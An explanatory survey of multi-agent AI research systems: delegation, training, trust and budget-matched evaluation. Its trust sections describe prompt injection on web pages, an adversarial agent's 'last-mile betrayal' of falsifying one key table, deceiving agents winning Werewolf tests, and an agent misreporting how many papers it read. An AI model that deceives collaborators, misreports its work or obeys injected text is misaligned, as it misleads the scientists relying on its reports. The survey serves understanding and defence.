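# Multi-agent systems for deep research and scientific discovery, and when their agents can be trusted

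## What research teams of AI agents are, and what trusting them means

A research team of AI agents is a group of programs, each running on a language model, that share the work of answering a question or making a scientific discovery. Some search the literature, while others propose hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data or review the others' writing. AI companies sell such teams as products, and researchers build their own. The scientist or agent who receives the result has usually not seen the work behind it and has to decide how far to rely on it.

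### Agents, tokens and context windows

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software lets it work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model as new text. The report does not count a system that answers in one pass, without this loop, as an agent. Words like "plan" describe behaviour here. The model produces text that would pass for planning if a person had written it.

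A very simple research agent needs only three actions. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) models a searching agent that can search the web, fetch a page, or stop and answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of an agent's loop as three equations:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

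Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, which consists of the task and every action so far with its result. The decision rule $\pi$, which the language model supplies, picks the next action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$, for instance the web, returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ adds the action and the observation to the history. The agent can use only this history and what the model learned in training. A page that it never fetched, or a caveat that another agent left out of a summary, cannot influence its next action.

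The history also has to fit into the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word. The newest models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have room for a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. A review of 300 papers at fifteen pages each would need 4,500 pages and overflow the window. Accuracy and recall also fall as the text grows longer, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

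### From one agent to a team

Dividing the reading among several agents is one way around this limit, because each agent has its own context window. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The agents may do this through messages, calls from one program to another, or files they can all read and edit. They can share a design, so ten running copies of one agent, each with its own history, count as ten agents.

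There are three basic arrangements. In a centralised team, a lead agent plans the work, assigns subtasks to subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's Research feature works this way, and other sources call the lead agent an orchestrator, main agent or supervisor. Independent workers each work alone, and a final step merges their outputs. Peers exchange messages directly, without a lead agent. Kim and colleagues add a hybrid, in which agents under a lead agent also talk to one another. For a literature review, a lead agent might give one subagent the trials from before 2015 and another those from 2015 onwards. Independent workers might all screen the same 500 abstracts, with a majority vote deciding whether to include each study, while peers might debate whether a disputed trial belongs in the review.

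The definitions differ on borderline cases. Kim and colleagues count independent workers as a multi-agent system, although workers who never see each other's output barely meet Reid and colleagues' criterion. Kim and colleagues count an agent that rereads and criticises its own draft as a single agent, because one model still makes every decision within one loop.

Teams of agents can read more than a single agent, but they incur what Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. A single agent can consult its whole history, whereas agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. A subagent that has read forty papers may send back one page. The lead agent must then either rely on that page or spend time and tokens going back to the papers, so the question of trust arises inside the team before any human sees a report.

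### Deep research and AI scientists

Deep research means answering a complex question through many rounds of searching and reading, then writing a report with citations. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is a competitive analysis of streaming platforms. The user types the request, and the system searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes before returning the report in the chat. At launch in February 2025, OpenAI warned that the system could invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* distinguishes deep research from deep search, which aims to find one specific piece of information and doesn't produce a long report.

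Products from different companies have come to work in much the same way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a common cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. One agent can do the whole cycle, or a team can divide it. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one such team. An orchestrator issues search tasks, several readers pull evidence from documents in parallel, an aggregator condenses the evidence for each task into a short report, and a writer produces the final text.

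An AI scientist goes further and carries out several stages of scientific work. The survey *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, December 2026) lists the stages that such systems connect: understanding the literature, generating hypotheses, planning experiments, using tools, running the experiments and analysing the data. The systems use feedback between stages, so new evidence shapes the next decision. For example, a system might read papers on a battery material, propose that an additive slows its decay, have a robotic laboratory test the idea, and revise the proposal based on the data. Some systems cover only some of these stages, such as Google's Co-Scientist, whose agents propose and rank hypotheses. Guo and colleagues expect human researchers to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability.

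### Origins

Computer scientists studied cooperating programs long before language models existed. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) traces the field to the distributed artificial intelligence of the 1970s and 1980s. In Reid G. Smith's Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one program announced a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awarded it to a bidder. In the 1990s researchers developed common languages for programs from different makers to exchange messages and negotiate, and from 2001 a second line of work tried to make the web readable for software agents. The older field's textbook definition, as *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) recounts it, covers both benevolent agents that collaborate and self-interested ones that compete. Programmers wrote the reasoning of those early agents by hand, whereas today's agents get theirs from a trained model.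 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) finds the old patterns of hierarchy, market and message passing still relevant to today's agents. Agents' abilities have risen quickly since late 2024, and deep research products spread during 2025. But few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents into teams, with coding tools the main exception.

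### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust an agent is to rely on it, and an agent is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) points out that people may trust an untrustworthy system, or may not trust a trustworthy one if its behaviour is opaque. For example, a scientist might trust an agent too much and paste its fluent but wrong summary into a grant application. Another might reread every paper because an accurate agent gave no sources, which is too little trust, or at least extra work caused by the agent's opacity.

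Agents rely on each other in the same sense. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats trust as a judgement about whether relying on another actor is warranted in a given context. This includes cases where one agent takes another's output as its input without a human looking at it first. The paper's examples are ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents write software in stages, with little checking of meaning between stages.

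An agent's statements about whom it trusts are weak evidence, so *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) adapts a measure from experimental economics. It tracks how much of a limited budget each agent spends on verifying its teammates, and treats less verification as more trust. In scenarios where the team faced adversity, the agent that formed trust fastest always won, and the agent that never formed trust always lost. Of the latter's deaths in the game, 99% came from a penalty for indecision and hardly any from misplaced trust. The ranking presumably depends on how heavily the designers penalized delay, but checking always uses some resources, and a team that rechecks every step may never finish its report.

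An agent deserves trust if it is competent at the task, is honest about what it did, and serves the principal it claims to serve. Honesty here means that its account matches the record of its actions, and the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent can fail on any one of these alone. One that screens clinical trials may miss relevant trials because it searches badly. It may find them all but report having read forty full papers when it opened twelve. Or it may search well and report its searches accurately, yet favour the products of a drug company that secretly runs it.

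Each question needs different evidence. Tasks with known answers measure competence. Checking honesty means comparing the agent's account of its work with a log of its searches and page visits. Allegiance depends on who runs the agent and whose instructions have reached it, so credentials and permissions matter here. Much writing on AI assistants uses two categories instead of three. For example, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of the field, cites a 2024 paper whose title describes justified trust as a function of competence and alignment, where alignment means roughly the fit between what a system pursues and what people want from it. For research agents, it helps to separate honesty from allegiance, because an agent that nobody has tampered with can still give a false account of its work.

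### Three settings

How much anyone can find out about an agent depends on who governs it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | Name in Reid and colleagues | Who governs the agents | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-organisation | Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Direct knowledge of each agent |
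| Federated | Federated governance | Several organisations, under agreed rules | The shared agreement, or a mediator who vouches |
| Open | Open environments | No common authority | Verification where it is possible, otherwise inference from behaviour |

Suppose a laboratory wants a review of all the trials of a migraine drug and runs every agent itself: a lead agent, subagents that search and read, and one that checks the draft. The laboratory picks the models, writes the instructions, sets the permissions and keeps the logs. The setting is the same if an outside company supplies the underlying model, since Reid and colleagues regard vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent. Because the laboratory knows directly how its agents were set up, it can be largely sure of their allegiance. It can judge their honesty only if someone reads the logs, and it still needs to test their competence.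 Even when every agent works for the same laboratory, the lead agent can copy a wrong number from a subagent's summary into the finished review.

A laboratory can easily leave this setting without noticing. If its agent writes to a trial's investigator for missing data, and the investigator's own agent replies, the system now includes an agent that the laboratory does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that the same can happen with customers and suppliers. Web pages can also connect a laboratory's agents to outside agents, because one agent may read what another has written. A page may even contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there so that the agent reading it takes it as an instruction. Riegler and Gautam, cited by Reid and colleagues, counted 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A review that draws on the open web is therefore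 partly in the open setting, even if the laboratory knows its own agents well.

If three universities share the review, each using its own agents on a third of the trials, no university can inspect another's agents or change their instructions. Instead, they rely on an agreement that sets out obligations, liability and how to handle disputes, and on shared infrastructure such as message formats, identity systems and monitoring. They may write the rules themselves or accept those of a mediator, such as a platform. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both sides follow a common framework. A university relies on its partner's agent because the partner has promised to run it in a certain way and is accountable for it.

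The wording of such promises matters because two agents can fill in the same field of a form and mean different things by it. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. In the review, the field might be "screened", which one university's agents enter after reading a title and another's after reading the whole paper. The merged table would then be wrong even though every agent was competent and honest. Partners may also have different interests. If one university holds a patent on the drug, its agents could follow the agreement's wording and still grade the drug's trials generously.

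In the open setting, the lead agent posts its question on a public forum and accepts help from strangers. An unknown agent sends back a table of sixty trials, with a result and a reference for each. The laboratory does not know who runs this agent or what its owner wants, and cannot be sure it is an agent at all. It can try to infer trustworthiness from behaviour, but Reid and colleagues consider this unreliable because the evidence builds up only over repeated dealings and an adversary can easily manipulate it. The stranger might return accurate tables for fifty small requests and then falsify an important one, a strategy they call last-mile betrayal.

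Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at spotting deceivers. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf that Reid and colleagues cite, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Werewolf players can judge one another by little except what they say, so the figure probably overstates the danger of being deceived by a table in which every row names a paper the laboratory can open. Testing agents in advance helps less in this setting than in the others. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability to do something from its propensity to do it under real conditions. The less a deployer knows about those conditions, the more its tests are limited to measuring capability. Such tests can still measure competence, but they may not measure honesty or allegiance.

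They advise assuming that any unknown counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. An organisation can limit what its own agent can do, or it can let the agent operate more widely and rely on public systems for identity and reputation, which were still largely immature in August 2026. For the migraine review, caution means treating the stranger's table as a list of leads, opening each paper and extracting the numbers afresh. This catches false rows even if nobody knows who the stranger is, but it misses trials that the stranger left out. Sixty accurate rows can still bias a review if someone chose them for their results.

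## How a lead agent divides a research question and combines the answers

When one organisation runs every agent in a team, the lead agent has the most influence over the result because it decides what each subagent looks for and which findings reach the reader. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how its lead agent does this, and researchers have since begun to measure these decisions and train models to make them.

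### One question from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the Research feature as it stood in June 2025. Anthropic asked it, for example, to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent failed to find the answer with slow, sequential searches. The multi-agent system found it by splitting the work among subagents.

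The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to memory outside its context window. The system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the plan could otherwise be lost during a long job. For the board members, a plan might split the companies into groups and set a common format for the names.

The lead agent then starts three to five subagents at once and sends each a written brief describing its subtask. Each subagent judges what its searches return, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. It can run three or more tool calls at the same time. Anthropic instructs it to start with short, broad queries because agents tended to write long, specific ones that returned few results. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. When the subagent finishes, it returns its findings, here a list of names.

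The lead agent combines the lists and decides whether they are enough. If some companies are missing, it can start more subagents or change its approach. In the 2025 version, it had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing, so it could not redirect a subagent partway through its search, and one slow subagent could delay the whole system. Once the lead agent stops searching, it passes all the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where each claim needs a citation. A citation can still point to a source that does not support the claim.

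*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) breaks a lead agent's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which subagent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Some of Anthropic's early agents failed to stop when they already had sufficient results, and others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

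### What a brief has to contain

According to Anthropic, a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. At first the company let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The subagents could not coordinate, so none could correct the overlap. The lead agent might have done better to ask one subagent for the causes of the 2021 shortage, assign later years to another subagent, and request a dated list with a source for each entry. Human testers also noticed that early agents tended to choose pages written to rank high in search engines over academic papers. Anthropic added advice on source quality, which helped.

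*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which the briefs worked well. The question was how many extras, meaning runs not credited to any batsman, were scored in an unnamed cricket match of the 1980s. In that match, one batsman was out in a rare way for which no bowler gets credit, three players were out without scoring, and three were run out. The side that won the toss won the match, and its top scorer was player of the match.

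The lead agent narrowed the riddle to five matches and gave one to each of five subagents, with the same checklist for all. Four matches failed at least one condition. The fifth, Pakistan against England in Karachi in 1987, met them all. The lead agent then reopened that scorecard itself, confirmed the details and added the 20 extras of one innings to the 14 of the other, which gave 34. The shared checklist let it compare the reports line by line without reading the searches behind them. But the answer depended on the list of five matches, which the lead agent didn't ask any subagent to check. If it had left the right match off the list, the reports would not have included that match, even if all five were accurate.

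A brief can also be too narrow. *LAGO* (2026) studied briefs for software repair by changing the model that divided the work while keeping the model that did it fixed. Training the dividing model raised the reported score from 34% to 40%, though the two systems also differed somewhat in their prompts and control flow. Most of the gains came on tasks where the untrained model had skipped verification or merged separate concerns into one broad subtask. The losses came from briefs so specific that the working agent missed unusual cases. When a small model filled both roles, the score fell to between 4% and 6%, so good briefs cannot make up for weak subagents.

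Some systems limit delegation in the lead agent's instructions. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so the company added instructions to use one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. *Mosaic* (2026) sets a hard limit of three subagents per batch and ten batches per question, and its subagents cannot start their own. Its instructions also require the lead agent to resolve conflicts between reports and fill important gaps with further research.

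Software can improve such instructions automatically, to some extent. In the system from *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, each task consists of a search query and a short description of what to extract. Reader agents tag each piece of evidence with its source's identifier, and an aggregator removes duplicates and reconciles or reports conflicts. With one-line prompts for all its agents, the system scored 0.513 out of 1. Automatic tuning raised the score to 0.705, while prompts that experts had refined for over a year scored 0.667. The test had only 50 questions, all in computer science, so the lead over the experts' prompts may not be reliable.

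Tuning was less successful at fixing how the work was divided. *MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to rewrite the prompts and software of a team of research agents over ten rounds. On 890 questions from DeepSearchQA, a test that asks for complete sets of answers, the share of fully correct responses rose from 67.27% to 71.88%. Most of the improvement came from stricter answer formats and a new tool for downloading files. On the training questions, poor decisions about when and how to use subagents remained about as common as before. The tuned team also took 250 subagent steps per question, up from 152, so extra work may account for part of its gain.

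### What the extra agents cost and what they add

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It did not give the two scores behind this percentage. The team's advantage was greatest on questions with many independent parts, like the one about board members.

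A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These associations don't show that more tokens would correct a given wrong answer, but they suggest that much of a team's advantage comes from using more tokens. Testing that requires comparing teams with single agents that use the same number of tokens.

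By 2026 the single agents had improved so much that they left less room for a team to help. R&D World (2026) gives BrowseComp scores from Anthropic's June 2026 documentation:

| Model | One agent | Team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 |

The gains can't be compared directly with the 90.2% figure, which was a percentage improvement on a different test. For Mythos 5, the team of agents made about 44% fewer errors than a single agent.

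Companies disagree about how large a team of agents should be. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has chosen large teams. Its Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents, as Zhang recounts, and Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* puts the limit for the later K2.6 at 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Anthropic has become more cautious. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) advises that single agents handle most business workflows well. According to Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (2026), that guidance also said that multi-agent systems usually use three to ten times as many tokens as single agents. In October 2026 Anthropic told developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. This advice is more credible because it runs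 against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, since the company charges developers by the token.

### Counting steps in sequence and in parallel

A team can do more work than a single agent and still finish sooner, so its total work and its running time need separate measures. Wu and colleagues use three. Let $N_M$ be the number of steps the lead agent takes, where a step is one tool call and starting a batch of subagents counts as one. Let $N_{g,i}$ be the number of steps that subagent $i$ takes in batch $g$. The sequential cost is the number of steps needed if everything ran one after another:

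$$C_{\text{seq}} = N_M + \sum_g \sum_i N_{g,i}$$

The critical-path cost counts only the longest-running subagent in each batch, because the others finish while the lead agent is waiting for it:

$$C_{\text{crit}} = N_M + \sum_g \max_i N_{g,i}$$

The speedup is the ratio of the two, $S = C_{\text{seq}} / C_{\text{crit}}$, and equals 1 when nothing runs in parallel.

Suppose a lead agent takes 4 steps and starts one batch of three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The sequential total is 4 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 56 steps. The critical path is 4 + 30 = 34 steps, so the speedup is 56/34, or about 1.65. The table compares this with a more even division of the same work, and with a team that adds a fourth subagent that only repeats another subagent's 18 steps.

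| Steps taken by the subagents | Sequential cost | Critical-path cost | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 30 | 56 | 34 | 1.65 |
| 17, 17, 18 | 56 | 22 | 2.55 |
| 17, 17, 18, 18 | 74 | 22 | 3.36 |

Dividing the work evenly saves 12 steps of waiting. Adding the useless subagent raises the speedup to 3.36 without saving any steps, because speedup is calculated relative only to the team's own workload. Wu and colleagues therefore consider speedup alongside accuracy, critical-path cost and total tokens. Steps are also an imperfect measure of time, since one web page may load in a second and another in a minute.

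### Training the lead agent alone

Developers can instruct a model to delegate, but they can also train it to delegate well through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many practice tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In a team, it is hard to decide which agents deserve the reward, because the team can reach a correct answer despite poor work by some subagents, or a wrong answer despite good work by others.

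In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI avoids this problem by training only the lead agent. The subagents are frozen, meaning that they run on fixed earlier versions of the model that do not change during training. From the lead agent's point of view, their reports are part of the environment, like search results. The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

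The main part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The Kimi Team added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for starting subagents, because a lead agent in training can learn to do everything itself, which they call serial collapse. That reward can also encourage the lead agent to start many subagents with no useful work to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, until only the final result counts. The team also limited the length of each attempt's critical path, which is its longest branch of work, so an extra subagent helped only if it shortened that path.

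Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with subagents and 60.6% alone, but the single agent had no way to manage a full context window. When a single agent could discard its accumulated history, it scored 74.9%. Better context management therefore achieved most of the 17.8-point gain without subagents, and the team's remaining advantage was 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts from many sources, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the team reached a given score in a quarter to a third of the time, or less.

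### Training both roles

Frozen subagents cannot learn to write better reports. LEAD-RL, a method Wu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, therefore trains both roles at once, using a single model that acts as lead agent or subagent depending on its instructions. It bases each subagent's credit on the team's result, then adjusts that credit according to the subagent's report.

For each practice question, the model makes four complete attempts. Attempt $j$ gets a reward $R_j$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The team's advantage measures how much better this attempt did than the average of the four:

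$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two attempts succeed and two fail, the successful ones get an advantage of about +1 and the failed ones about −1. Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

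The simplest way to train both roles is to give every agent the team's advantage, which Wu and colleagues call shared team credit. This rewards a subagent for a misleading report if the lead agent ignored it, and punishes a subagent for a good report that the lead agent failed to use. LEAD-RL uses a separate model to judge each report. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and what the subagent's tools returned, but not the team's final answer.

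A report is helpful if it supplies accurate, supported information that advances the research, which includes ruling out a plausible wrong candidate. It is harmful if it makes a confident and seriously misleading claim. Everything else is neutral, including a cautious search that found nothing and a correct guess without evidence. Verdicts in which the judge reports less than 0.8 confidence also become neutral. The label $c$ then determines how much of the team's advantage $A$ the subagent receives:

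$$g(c,A) = \begin{cases} \max(A,0) & \text{if helpful} \\ A & \text{if neutral} \\ \min(A,0) & \text{if harmful} \end{cases}$$

With advantages of +1 and −1, the rule gives these results:

| Report | Team's answer correct | Team's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The judge can only cancel a subagent's credit or blame. A harmful report in a successful attempt gets zero instead of a penalty, and a helpful report in a failed attempt gets zero instead of a reward. This limits the damage from a mistaken verdict. The lead agent always receives the team's full advantage. The method also scales down the subagents' values and divides them by the number of subagents with non-zero credit, so that a large batch does not dominate training.

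Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the same model on BrowseComp. All three reinforcement learning methods started from a version already trained on example runs.

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful reports | Critical-path cost per question | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 72.50% | 12.89% | 403.37 | 1.35 |
| Lead agent trained alone | 70.39% | 11.21% | 421.76 | 1.42 |
| Both trained, shared team credit | 71.00% | 13.84% | 323.30 | 1.39 |
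| Both trained, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 9.87% | 244.22 | 1.71 |

Training with LEAD-RL produced a model that was 2.49 points more accurate than training with shared team credit did, and its critical-path cost was 24.5% lower. But shared credit had made the model less accurate than it was at the start, and LEAD-RL gained only 0.99 points over the starting version. It also took 39.5% fewer steps than the starting version, which is more impressive, particularly because the reward did not include the number of steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports reduce the need for corrective searches, but they did not measure this directly.

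The fall in harmful reports calls for some caution because the rates rely on the same kind of judgement that shaped the training. Even after training, the judge labelled about one report in ten harmful, so a lead agent that accepts every report will regularly take in misleading claims.

Training the lead agent alone, as Moonshot AI did, reduced accuracy in this experiment, possibly because the updated model then filled both roles after being trained for only one. *Kimi K2.5* reports no comparison with joint training, and the models and software differ, so the best method may depend on the system. Training clearly helped Ling-3-Flash, the model Wu and colleagues used. Before any of their training, it scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. Afterwards, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents.

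### How well current models lead

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the lead agent's work separately by preventing it from doing the task itself. The lead agent has no tools and sees only part of the material. It must create subagents, choose a model for each from a fixed pool, and combine what they return. The benchmark has 400 problems in eight tasks, including searching the web to fill in a table, writing a long survey from many papers, and finding the cause of a software failure.

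Of the ten models in the lead role, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.49 out of 100, and came first on six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.51, and the weakest model scored 25.15. Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 87.84 at downloading the right set of files, 38.67 at filling in tables from the web and 10.00 at finding the cause of a failure.

Gao and colleagues had a language model grade how the lead agents worked, and the agents consistently scored lower on combining reports than on dividing the task or assigning subagents. The gap was largest in web tables and long surveys, the two tasks closest to deep research. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

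Lead agents performed better when they had notes from earlier runs on how to organise the work, practical tips, and the strengths and weaknesses of each subagent model. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score for finding causes of failures rose from 10.00 to 16.42, and its score for web tables rose from 38.67 to 41.59. Across four tasks, removing the notes on subagent models reduced performance the most. A lead agent evidently assigns work better when it has evidence of how competent its subagents are.

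In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 166 workplace tasks, such as managing courses and analysing company data. They marked 77 of the tasks in advance as not justifying subagents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used subagents on 93.5% of those 77 anyway. It cost $4.20 more per task and solved fewer tasks than when it worked alone. MiniMax-M3 delegated too little, working alone on 79.7% of the tasks that did justify subagents. Only Kimi K3 became more successful, faster and cheaper with subagents available, and it delegated sparingly.

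Even a nearly ideal division of work had limited value on these office tasks. When Ding and colleagues gave one model their own plan for each task, it succeeded about as often as it did without subagents. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer critical-path steps but cost roughly 3.2 times as much. Deep research could still benefit more, since a broad web search may gain more from parallel work than office tasks do.

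Ding and colleagues also looked at tasks that a model solved alone but failed once it could delegate. In over half of these cases, a subagent's failure carried through to the final result.

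## When a team does better than one agent with the same budget

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than the single agent it is compared with. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds make about fifteen calls, whereas a single agent may make only one. If the team scores higher, the agents may have helped one another, or the team may have benefited from extra attempts and more room to reason. Anthropic's 90.2% improvement came from a kind of system that typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmark scores mix the benefit of collaboration with the benefit of a larger computing budget.

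Researchers have therefore begun to compare teams with single agents on the same budget. In most of these comparisons, the single agent does as well or better, but teams do much better on some tasks.

### Extra attempts without any discussion

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This is called voting, or self-consistency, and it involves no communication. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, voting accounted for all of the gain from debate. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five copies of the model reached 71.5%. A vote over the five copies' first answers, before they had exchanged any messages, scored 74.7%. The extra attempts therefore added nearly 8 points, and the discussion then lowered the score by about 3.

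This case comes from an audit of nine published studies in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026), which sets out rules for fair comparisons. *PACE* divides a budget into six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so the rule depends on which side used more. A team's gain counts only if the team beats a single-agent baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. A baseline that used no more of it and scored at least as well rules the gain out. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the five first answers were part of the debate, so the vote could not have used more resources than the debate.

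A vote over five answers is in fact a lenient test for a five-agent debate. Suppose $K$ agents talk for $T$ rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before replying. If $r$ is the share of a call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate costs as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. For five agents and three rounds this is $15 + 40r$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 multiple-choice questions, and it used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. The debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 13,982. The difference was within the margin of error, but the vote was cheaper.

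The audit covered 516 team configurations. On average, the teams scored 5.1 percentage points lower than baselines that pooled several answers, by voting or another method. With budget-matched baselines included, the average deficit was 4.2 points, and the team did no better than the baseline in 74% of 474 comparisons. Teams beat a single pass in 123 of the comparisons that also reported a pooled baseline. In 53 of those, the team did not beat the pooled baseline, though most of these 53 wins over a single pass were small enough to be noise.

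These averages describe the nine studies, not the whole field. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The rule left 109 configurations undecided because the team was ahead but its baseline had a smaller budget or no reported budget. The team earned credit for a gain in 51 configurations.

### One long line of reasoning

A single agent can also use its budget to think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. Each question required several linked facts. For example, a question might ask for the population of the town where a film's director was born. Four models answered questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, without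 tools.

The single agent received the whole budget in one call, and the teams divided it in five ways. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, a worker handled each step and passed on its result, and a final agent wrote the answer. The other four teams solved subtasks in parallel, took on roles such as fact extractor and sceptic, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the single agent and three of the teams, averaged over the models and both collections.

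| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With a 100-token limit, neither the single agent nor the teams had room for useful reasoning. From 500 to 2,000 tokens the single agent led every team, and above that the best teams came within a point of it. Models often stopped well short of the limit, and the single agents matched the best teams with fewer thinking tokens. Teams did better in some cases, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue with a 5,000-token limit, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list and resolve ambiguities before answering,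 it reached 45.5%, so most of that gap came from how much the model reasoned.

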